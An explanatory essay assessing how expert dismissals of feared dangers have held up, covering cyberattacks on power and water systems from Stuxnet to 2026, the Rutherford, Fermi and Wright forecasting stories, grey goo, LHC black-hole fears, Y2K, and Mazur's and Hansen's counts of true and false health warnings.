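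Stuxnet's strategic effect was modest. Iran kept enriching uranium throughout, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz. Stuxnet may have postponed that bombing, which would support Rid's claim that code replaces violence, but nobody can show what Israel would have done without it.

The first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack came on 23 December 2015, when attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. On 17 December 2016 a second attack cut roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for a little over an hour. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

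These events showed that hackers could cause blackouts. Lewis's estimate of "a few hours", made thirteen years earlier, was also remarkably close because, as he had said, utilities are used to failures.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 allowed a direct comparison between cyberattacks and explosives. That April, Ukrainian defenders and foreign security companies stopped a Russian cyberattack that, according to a Ukrainian energy official, would have left about two million people without power. The unit behind it caused an outage in October, on a day of mass missile strikes. Although Russia had the world's most experienced grid hackers, it relied mainly on missiles and drones, which have since destroyed so much generating capacity that Ukrainian cities have had rationed electricity for whole winters.

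### NotPetya, Triton and hospitals

The most expensive cyberattack of this period did little physical damage. NotPetya, a program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread around the world within hours and permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached. The White House put the total cost at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

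Lewis thought the risks of using cyberweapons against an opponent's economy were "probably too great for any country to contemplate", a prediction that readers of his paper seldom mention. NotPetya contradicts it. Russia evidently disagreed with Lewis and found the sanctions and indictments that followed tolerable. But Lewis was right that the economic damage from malicious software would outgrow the physical damage. He cited damage estimates of $3 billion to $15 billion for a virus that a student in the Philippines had released in 2000, though he suspected they were too high. Smith's warning that viruses infect friends also came true when NotPetya hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

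A program called Triton was more alarming but did far less harm. In 2017 it got into the safety system that is meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant before an explosion or toxic leak. The plant shut down, apparently because the attackers made a mistake, and nobody was injured. The US Treasury later sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the attack. Triton is the best evidence that somebody was willing to risk killing people with code, but nobody outside the operation knows whether the attackers meant to kill anyone.

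Malicious code has probably contributed to deaths in a less dramatic way, through ransom attacks on hospitals. When criminals lock a hospital's computers, patients wait longer or travel further for treatment. In 2020, a woman died after her ambulance had to bypass the university hospital in Düsseldorf. Prosecutors investigated a possible homicide charge but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The evidence was stronger in London, where a hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that an attack on a laboratory company had delayed a patient's blood test, and that the delay was one of several factors in the patient's death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and during such attacks and estimated that 42 to 67 Medicare patients had died as a result between 2016 and 2021. The estimate covers only one insurance programme, so the full number is likely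 to be higher.

These deaths make Green's claim that nobody had ever been killed this way out of date, although he was describing the past and writing about terrorists. The deaths fit Rid's account of indirect harm, and they are not war by Rid's definition because the criminals wanted money.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on energy and water systems have become more common since 2025, so the doubters' record could soon get worse. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a small Norwegian dam for about four hours, without causing damage. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. On 29 December attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. According to Poland's computer emergency team, operators lost contact with the farms, but power generation and heating continued.

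A few days later, on 3 January 2026, much of Caracas went dark while American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and unnamed officials told reporters that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. American aircraft were bombing parts of the city at the same time, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the blackout was due to a cyberattack. If the officials were right, a strong state used a short blackout against a weak one to help its soldiers, almost exactly as Gartzke expected.

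In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days, much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts lasted. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports that a minister confirmed the incident, the Telegraph's sources blamed Iran, and the country's power supply was not noticeably affected. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) adds that officials saw no threat to the wider grid. This supports Lewis's view that a large grid can lose one part without much trouble.

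At around the same time, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States, according to Zorz. Lewis had written that an attacker would have to disrupt several hundred American water systems at once, and keep them down, to gain any strategic benefit. The 2026 attack was perhaps a tenth of that size. But in 2002 Lewis didn't think even a state could manage many sustained attacks at once, and coordination on this scale makes that judgment less certain.

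More attacks may follow. *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) reports a new campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group that experts hold responsible for earlier attacks on American water utilities. The security company Palo Alto Networks says the group is becoming bolder and more destructive. The company sells protection against such attacks, so Smith would have advised some caution about its assessment.

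False alarms are also common. On 26 November 2026, parts of Israel lost power for about 20 minutes, which the national electricity company blamed on a short circuit (Cedar News, *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages*, 2026). Two days later, Industrial Cyber Brief, an automated news service, relayed a newspaper report of a cyberattack, apparently about the same outage, and rated it "critical" (*Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities*, 2026). Lewis complained about such alarms in 2002, recalling that American officials had suspected Iraq or China of breaking into Pentagon computers before they found that two Californian teenagers had done it.

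In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or a war, though there is no public record of it having done so. The doubters' good record comes from a period without a war between great powers. The largest open question is whether it would hold in one, and it would be rash to assume so.

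### Which doubts held

| Expert | The denial | Link | Events to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, 1998 | Viruses are no use as weapons | Capability | Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Failed, after about 11 years |
| Lewis, 2002 | No country would risk cyberattacks on an opponent's economy | None of the five; a claim about motive | NotPetya cost about $10 billion | Failed, after 15 years at most |
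| Lewis, 2002 | A digital Pearl Harbor is unlikely, and attacks on infrastructure would be short-lived | Failure of defences, and harm at the stated scale | Blackouts have lasted hours; none is known in the United States | Held |
| Green, 2002 | Terrorists could not realistically kill on a large scale by computer | Access, and harm at the stated scale | No known case | Held |
| Rid, 2012 | No cyberattack has been an act of war in itself, and none is likely to be | Harm, by his definition | No attack clearly meets all three conditions | Held |
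| Gartzke, 2013 | Cyberattacks alone cannot conquer a country or, in most cases, coerce one | Harm at the stated scale | No known case | Held |

Lewis called a digital Pearl Harbor only "unlikely", so the verdict on that row is at most mild evidence of his good judgment. The warnings may also have helped prevent such an attack. Governments and utilities have spent heavily on security since the 1990s, and the attack that Ukraine stopped in 2022 shows that defenders can prevent real harm. But Lewis argued partly that operators would respond and recover, so a successful defence counts in his favour.

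Whether Green was right about terrorists depends on which groups count as terrorists. The United States links CyberAv3ngers to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which it has listed as a foreign terrorist organisation since 2019, so the attacks on water utilities could count as terrorism under American law. But Green was writing about groups like al Qaeda, which still prefer bombs and guns. Lewis explained why in 2002: explosions are frightening, and people may mistake a cyberattack for an ordinary fault. Cyberattacks were also expensive, but AI models that can break into networks by themselves may lower the cost.

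Lewis had already changed his explanation by 2009. After attacks on American and South Korean websites that July, he wrote that nobody had yet seen a serious cyberattack "only because the political circumstances" that would justify one to a foreign military had not arisen, according to Threatpost's *Cyberterror Not a Credible Threat*. This reason is much less comforting than the one he gave in 2002, because political circumstances can change quickly.

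### Could events have refuted Rid?

Rid's thesis could have been proved wrong. If a government had used a cyberattack to derail trains carrying chemicals, as Panetta warned, then admitted it and threatened more attacks until its enemy gave in, the attack would have met all three conditions. Rid said such an attack was unlikely, and none has happened.

But his definition leaves out most of the events that people feared. If a blackout killed hundreds of people in a cold winter and nobody established who caused it, Rid would have to call it sabotage. If the same blackout came on the first night of an invasion, it would be part of an ordinary war. Attackers usually hide their role in cyberattacks and seldom make demands, so nearly all cyberattacks fail the political or the instrumental condition, whether or not they are violent.

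The word "potentially" allows a broad reading of the violence condition. Cutting off power in Ukraine in December could kill someone who depends on electric heating or a medical device. A critic who counts that as potential lethality, and who accepts the American indictments as attribution, could argue that the 2015 blackout met two of Rid's three conditions and lacked only a demand. Triton was more clearly able to kill, but its purpose is unknown. Neither case qualifies on the most natural reading of Rid's conditions, so the verdict is "held", but that verdict is of very little use to a power company deciding how many spare transformers to buy.

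Scholars still argue about the word "cyberwar". *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (July 2026) still cites Rid, Stone and Gartzke. Rid predicted that cyberwar would not take place. Stone declared in his title that it would, but he opened with "Well perhaps not" and said he meant only to show that it could. Both can be right, and so far no cyberattack has forced either of them to concede.

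## Famous stories of experts proved wrong, and dismissals that held

People who distrust expert dismissals usually cite stories much older than those of cyberwar or gene drives, and three come up often. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine", and in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility".

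Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses all three stories in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. He concludes that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, that is a reason to doubt it but not "to bet our lives against it". The notes to his 80,000 Hours interview, *#72*, also include the stories about Fermi and Wright. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had already used the same stories to argue that a big development often looks decades away, even to the people about to make it. He expected no unmistakable warning before machines match human intelligence.

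Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, agreed with much of this but thought the stories were weaker evidence than they seemed. He examined each one in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020).

### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, gave his words as "the merest moonshine". The same page called the neutron, discovered the year before, "a very powerful weapon of research".

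Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context. He was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at light atoms. A lithium nucleus that absorbed a proton released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton carried, but only about one proton in a hundred million had this effect. At half a million electronvolts per proton, the machine used about three million times as much energy as it released, and nobody has ever produced net energy by that method.

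Rutherford also made a broader claim, which covered every method. An editor's footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes him on the commercial control of atomic energy: "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." A reactor generated electricity in 1951, and Britain opened a large nuclear power station in 1956, so this claim was proved wrong within 23 years.

Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. Backreaction quotes the historian John Jenkin, who suggests that Rutherford foresaw a dreadful weapon and talked down atomic energy to "disguise and postpone" it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. Ord mentions the possibility that Rutherford was insincere, but replies that the public would still have been wrong to trust him. Aird would limit that lesson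 to cases where experts have a motive to hide a danger. Jenkin's theory is hard to test, because Rutherford could have given the same speech whether he was hiding the prospect of a bomb or didn't believe in one.

Ord writes that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning". Szilard recalled that he read about the speech in a newspaper and was still thinking about it as he crossed a London street, when it occurred to him that an element that gives off two neutrons for each one it absorbs could keep a reaction going by itself. But according to the BBC's *A Point of View*, he also told another version, in which the idea came in early October, after weeks of thought.

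Either way, Rutherford had provoked the man who proved him wrong, and Aird thought this made the error less surprising. A commenter replied that it made technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his speech's effect. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly backfired, that would be worse news than anything Ord had claimed. The commenter's argument is stronger, though one example gives no reason to think that dismissals regularly backfire.

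The following five years are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the speech is, because by the end of them even Szilard, the most hopeful man in the field, was as wrong about the timing as Rutherford had been. Szilard had no element that would work, and he first suspected beryllium because the published mass of helium was wrong. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he failed to raise £2,000 for experiments. On 21 December 1938, after another candidate had failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Germany had split uranium.

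### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions in case Germany built a bomb. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to tell Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. He said there was a remote possibility that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this is not remote if it means "we may die of it". Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor.

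Ord gives the 10 per cent figure only in a footnote. Aird pointed out that things with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the odds well. If so, the problem was the wording, as it was with "serious possibility", which Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted in many different ways.

One commenter answered that a forecast whose wording misleads everybody is in practice about as bad as a wrong one. If experts who privately believe in a 10 per cent chance habitually say "remote", the public can't learn from them whether a danger is close. That is correct, and Ord's advice about public statements still holds. But listeners can easily address this problem by asking for a number, as Rabi did. The same commenter added that even at 10 per cent, Fermi thought the reaction was probably impossible, so he lacked most of the information he needed.

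In Szilard's full account, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already raised it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard said they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean taking precautions. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, saw the neutrons after one afternoon's work with a rented gram of radium. Fermi soon saw them too, and then spent months with Szilard looking for a way to sustain the reaction. He seems to have meant 10 per cent literally, as odds worth testing at once.

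All of this comes from what Szilard remembered some twenty years later, and the story has changed further in retelling. In Szilard's account, Fermi wanted to publish and won the argument, at least at first, and the papers appeared in April 1939. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says Fermi lost. The page's question about what physical argument lay behind "Nuts!" is a good one, but Szilard didn't record any such argument.

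### Wright's fifty years

The only source for Wright's fifty-year prediction is Wright himself. According to Aviation Quotations, he told the story in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. Aird suggested that Wright might have invented the remark to make a better speech, embellished it in memory, or said it once in frustration.

Frustration seems the most likely reason for Wilbur Wright's remark that people would not fly for fifty years. In the summer of 1901 the brothers' new glider had too little lift, and its longest flight was 389 feet. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". He was 34, so this roughly agrees with fifty years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Whatever his exact words, Wilbur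 was discouraged and said them privately to his brother, so nobody else could have relied on them.

Wright also told his audience in Paris that the shock had made him give up all prediction. Yet in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he still maintained that anyone else would need at least five years to solve flight independently. Unlike the famous remark, this forecast exists in writing. It aged badly too. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris in January 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the Channel in 1909, though the Wrights' admirers could dispute how independent Blériot was.

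Ord also mentions a "staggering list" of scientists who thought aeroplanes impossible or decades away. Aird checked two quotations from one such list and could confirm only one. Some dismissals of this kind are genuine. In October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in print that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He concluded that a machine big enough to carry a man is at a disadvantage. The Wrights flew two months later. Newcomb's geometry was right, but it applies only to enlarging a fixed design, and the brothers had a better design and a light engine. His article would make a much better anecdote than Wright's remark, because he was eminent and gave his reasons publicly.

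### What four stories can prove

Aird's most important objection would apply even if every story were true. He counted four cases, including the general surprise at nuclear weapons, and guessed that Ord and Yudkowsky had either looked for expert failures or remembered the ones that supported their argument. If so, the evidence is only that people who wanted four examples could find four. Aird thought this almost as likely if experts are right 99 per cent of the time as if they are right 1 per cent of the time.

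A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose libraries hold 10,000 expert dismissals. If experts are right 99 per cent of the time, 100 of these dismissals were wrong, and if experts are right 1 per cent of the time, 9,900 were wrong. A writer who needs four failures can easily find them in either case. But if the writer drew four dismissals at random, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.99⁴, or 96 per cent, if experts are right 1 per cent of the time, and 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, if they are right 99 per cent of the time.

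Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances for the research group AI Impacts, replied that even hand-picked examples are informative if the set they come from is small. If history contains only about 100 important inventions, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 per cent of important inventions took almost the whole world by surprise, no matter how anyone chose the examples. Aird called this a good point.

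Kokotajlo's 2 per cent is a minimum share of inventions, and it depends on who draws up the list. It doesn't show how often dismissals fail, because nobody has counted the dismissals. The bomb surprised the world largely because governments hid it. As Aird noted, this limits the comparison with technologies that companies develop more openly.

Another commenter doubted that these stories were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and complained that one can always find some reason why a failed prediction wasn't serious. That is a real danger with the excuses made above for Rutherford and Fermi. Setting the rules for choosing cases in advance helps. Under this reference's rules, Fermi's and Wright's remarks would not qualify because they were private. Rutherford's was public, but it would not qualify either, because he was responding to hopes of cheap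 power rather than to a warning.

### Smalley and the nanobots

Dismissals that hold rarely become famous, but the dismissal of "grey goo" did. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines far smaller than a cell that would build things by placing molecules in exact positions. He warned that self-copying assemblers might escape and consume the living world. If each one copied itself every 1,000 seconds, a single assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, provided they found enough material and energy.

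Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, replied in Scientific American in 2001. He calculated that a single assembler handling a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of anything, so the idea depends on assemblers that copy themselves. He gave two reasons why it would fail. An assembler would have to hold every atom near a reaction to control it, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

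Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins. In their 2003 debate in Chemical & Engineering News, Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme might do precise chemistry, but said it would need water and so could not make most of what Drexler wanted. He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

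Smalley's denial has held, since nobody had built a self-replicating assembler by December 2026. In 2013 chemists at Manchester reported an artificial molecule that joins three amino acids in a set order, but it works in solution, takes hours to add each one and can't copy itself. Still, Smalley's argument about fingers ruled out only one design, so it didn't justify denying them all. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that factories based on Drexler's ideas would not need machines that copy themselves freely. Drexler thought runaway replicators were avoidable, though somebody might still build them on purpose.

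### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The physicists who dismissed fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, had a stronger argument. In 2001 several theorists calculated that if space has extra dimensions of a certain kind, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes, perhaps one a second. Most physicists expected such holes to evaporate instantly. Critics pointed out that nobody had seen a black hole evaporate, and in March 2008 two of them sued in Hawaii to stop the collider.

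CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, published a safety review that year which did not depend on evaporation. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. For one proton striking another at rest to match an LHC collision of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), it needs an energy of about

E = (14 TeV)² / (2 × 0.00094 TeV) ≈ 100,000 TeV

where 0.00094 TeV is the proton's mass expressed as energy. Many cosmic rays exceed that. The reviewers estimated that nature had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, which is still here.

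A good objection to this is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in a 2008 paper by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. If such black holes could destroy the Earth within a few billion years, they would have destroyed white dwarfs much sooner, but astronomers can see old white dwarfs. Using stars as evidence also avoids a bias in the first argument, which is that observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived.

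Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later argued that if an argument implies a risk of one in a billion, the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake is probably far larger, and that chance limits how confident anyone should be. Separate arguments help because they are unlikely to share a mistake. The LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010 and has detected no black holes, so the denial has held.

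### The Year 2000 bug

The Year 2000 bug is harder to classify. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Early warnings, such as Peter de Jager's "Doomsday 2000" in Computerworld in 1993, were about real faults. When Chrysler tested one of its car plants by setting the clocks forward, the security system locked and nobody could get out. The most extreme later warnings were of long blackouts and a global recession. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

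Very little went wrong on the night the year 2000 began. Some date errors did harm people. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, so the basic warning was true. The dispute is over whether repairs averted a catastrophe, as Umpleby thought, or none was ever coming, as Meadows thought.

Meadows's best evidence is that countries such as Russia and Italy started late or spent little and had few problems. This suggests that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, but the comparison is imperfect because those countries relied less on computers or ran software that American suppliers had already repaired. Small firms that planned to fix things only when they broke also did well, though the same objection applies to those that used repaired software.

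How well a dismissal of the Y2K warnings aged depends heavily on when it was made. In 1996 Nicholas Zvegintzov, a specialist in software maintenance, called the Y2K business a "racket and ruse". Huge repairs followed, so whether he was right to deny serious harm is unresolved. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, published his reasons not to panic in late 1999, after checking his own university's systems. Most of the repairs were finished by then, so he was predicting what would happen with them in place, and his prediction held.

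### How much an argument rules out

A physical argument doesn't guarantee that a dismissal is sound. Newcomb and Rutherford each used one to show that a particular method would fail, then dismissed the goal itself. Smalley did the same, though his dismissal has held so far. The argument about cosmic rays and stars is better because it doesn't depend on how a black hole might form, whether it evaporates or which theory of extra dimensions is right. Fermi apparently offered only a single word and then a number, whereas the physicists who made this argument published their calculations and answered the strongest objection to them.

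People have since tried to find an argument for Fermi's dismissal. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* describes one, that if chain reactions were possible, the Earth would already have exploded. The page rightly rejects it, because engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. The collider argument looks similar, but it works because a cosmic ray striking a proton at that energy is essentially the same event as a collision in the machine. Only the speed of the debris differs, which is why the argument needed the dense stars. No such natural experiment exists for a terrorist with drones or a government with a cyberweapon, so experts who dismiss those dangers have to rely on judgments about what people will want and how well defenders will respond.

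## Counts of past warnings: how many were true

To find out how often warnings come true, somebody has to list warnings and check what became of each hazard. Four well-chosen stories can't show this. Two research projects have done it on a useful scale for dangers to health and the environment, and their headline figures look incompatible. The sociologist Allan Mazur judged 42 per cent of the alarms he studied to be false. Steffen Foss Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, and two colleagues examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation and could confirm only 4.5 per cent of them.

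### Mazur's 31 alarms

Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) reviews 31 health warnings that made the American news between 1948 and 1971. They included warnings about thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, X-rays and the flavouring MSG, according to Resources for the Future's notice for a talk he gave, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

Mazur took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. The team chose 45 for detailed study. It wanted a representative set but followed no fixed criteria. The Grantome summary of Mazur's research grant describes a plan to re-evaluate more than 40 such case studies, and Mazur's book covers the 31 that concern health.

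Mazur wanted old cases because scientists had had decades to settle them. According to the *Resources* review of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, many of the judgments had changed since Lawless wrote. Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were true and 13 were false.

Two of his articles from the same project show how he weighed the evidence. *Looking Back* (Mazur and Jacobson, 1999) examines cyclamate, a sweetener that three-quarters of Americans were consuming by the end of the 1960s. On 1 October 1969 Jacqueline Verrett, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said on television that cyclamate deformed chicken embryos. Viewers had thalidomide fresh in their minds. Later that month the manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, released a study in which 8 of 80 rats developed bladder tumours after eating large amounts of cyclamate mixed with saccharin. American law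 forbade any food additive that causes cancer in animals, so the government banned cyclamate from ordinary food and drink.

Mazur and Jacobson checked each fear against later work. Toxicologists had stopped using injected eggs to test for human birth defects, because a chicken embryo has nothing like a placenta, and feeding tests in mammals found no defects. By 1982 scientists had run about twenty new feeding studies without finding cancer, and two attempts to repeat Abbott's result had failed. Mazur and Jacobson concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer or birth defects "as once feared". But they also listed newer suspicions, including shrunken testicles in animals on high doses and the possibility that cyclamate helps other substances cause cancer. They wrote that cyclamate's defenders saw a new suspicion appear whenever an old one was refuted, while critics thought any of the suspicions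 might prove correct.

In *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, Mazur (2001) relied on the best-designed studies and on expert panels, because partisans had written so much of the literature. Opponents of fluoride in drinking water had publicised figures showing more cancer deaths in American cities that added it. The figures were not properly adjusted for age, and cities with older residents have more cancer deaths with or without fluoride. A National Research Council panel reviewed more than 50 studies and found no credible evidence of a link between fluoride and cancer.

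A warning that turns out false may still have been reasonable when it was made. Mazur did not think the opponents of fluoride had been foolish, and he called it "reckless" of health officials to promote fluoride nationwide when they had only crude comparisons between towns and examinations of children after three or four years.

The verdicts can also change again. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that water containing more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. American towns aim for about half that level, and the programme could not say whether that amount does any harm. Still, fluoride's safety looks less settled now than it did in 2001.

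### Signs that were visible early

Mazur also wanted to know whether a newspaper reader could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start, so he recorded who first raised each alarm, what biases its main promoters had and how the press covered it.

According to Resources, the source of a warning mattered most. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from a government agent or a citizens' advocacy group. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Those that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were "no more or less likely to be valid" than those that got routine coverage.

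The fluoride dispute suggests why isolation might matter. Mazur found that opposition peaked when Americans were anxious about something larger, such as communism in the early 1950s or pollution around 1970. New evidence contributed little to these peaks.

He also noticed that opponents of fluoride and opponents of nuclear weapons tests made nearly the same argument, though they usually came from opposite ends of politics. Both objected that distant authorities were exposing millions of people, without their consent, to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones. The argument was much stronger for fallout. By later estimates, the Nevada tests caused tens of thousands of thyroid cancers. How a warning sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true, which is one reason to look at its source instead.

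The biggest environmental warning of the period, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring*, was right about the damage to wildlife even though it had neither of Mazur's good signs. Carson was a gifted writer with some scientific training, but she did not work at a research institution. Her warning was not isolated either, since her readers remembered thalidomide and the cranberry scare of 1959, when a cabinet secretary announced just before Thanksgiving that some of the crop contained a weedkiller.

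The signs may be unreliable even as averages. Mazur derived them from 31 cases, and nobody seems to have tested them on others. Classifying a warning's source also takes judgment. Verrett, for example, was a government employee describing her own laboratory work, so she could belong in either group. The method is somewhat circular, because Mazur used the later consensus of scientific institutions to judge which warnings were true, so warnings that began in those institutions had an advantage.

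### The search for needless regulation

Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a suspected danger before the proof is complete. Critics say that this leads to a mass of pointless rules. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) responded to this political argument by looking for such rules. Hansen and Tickner later expanded the work into a chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for a European Environment Agency report.

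They defined a regulatory false positive by two conditions. First, the authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. (Ordering more research does not count.) Second, later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95 per cent, that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected.

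They searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called false positives. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then against national reviews, and used individual journal articles only if there were no reviews. The table shows how they sorted the cases.

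| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The hazard exists, and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm, but no government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic cleared one danger and left out others | 7 | Nuclear power |
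| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | A government acted, and the hazard was later cleared with high confidence | 4 | Saccharin |

About a third of the alleged false positives were therefore real risks, and slightly more than a third were undecided. The four confirmed cases have little in common:

- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, after an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated, and the epidemic never came.
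- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism turned out to be irrelevant to humans.
- American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, over fears for consumers that later reviews did not support.
- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, expecting a disease called Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the crop again. The disease returned, but did far less damage.

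Of these cases, only saccharin and food irradiation fit the critics' complaint that governments wrongly restrict products or technologies. Swine flu and corn blight are natural hazards.

Hansen and Tickner also thought that most of the four decisions were sensible at the time. Nobody could have known in 1977 that the saccharin result would apply only to rats. The swine flu decision fitted three widely held theories about when epidemics return, although a British team had injected six volunteers with the virus and found only minor symptoms in four of them.

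### Why 42 per cent and 4.5 per cent can both be right

Of Mazur's 31 warnings, 13 were false alarms (42 per cent), while four of Hansen's 88 cases were confirmed (4.5 per cent). The percentages differ mainly because Hansen's cases are complaints that a government had overreacted, rather than warnings. The 4.5 per cent is the share of those complaints that passed a strict test, so it does not directly measure how many warnings are false.

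A warning that no government acted on can't be a false positive under Hansen's definition, however wrong it was. The clearest example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. The claim came from a 1998 paper about 12 children, and large studies found no such link. Ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for the finding in 2004. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so the case counts as an "unregulated alarm" and is left out of the total. Mazur's count could include such a case, because he asked only whether the hazard was real.

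Leaving such cases out also makes false alarms look less harmful. Hansen and Tickner wrote that the harm from false positives had been mainly economic, apart from the deaths linked to the swine flu vaccine. But British parents who believed the MMR claim did not have their children vaccinated. In 2012 and 2013, measles spread through the Swansea area, where many of those children lived, and one man died.

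Not all 11 unregulated alarms were false, though. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. It seems to be classed as unregulated because the manufacturer withdrew it from sale without a formal ban.

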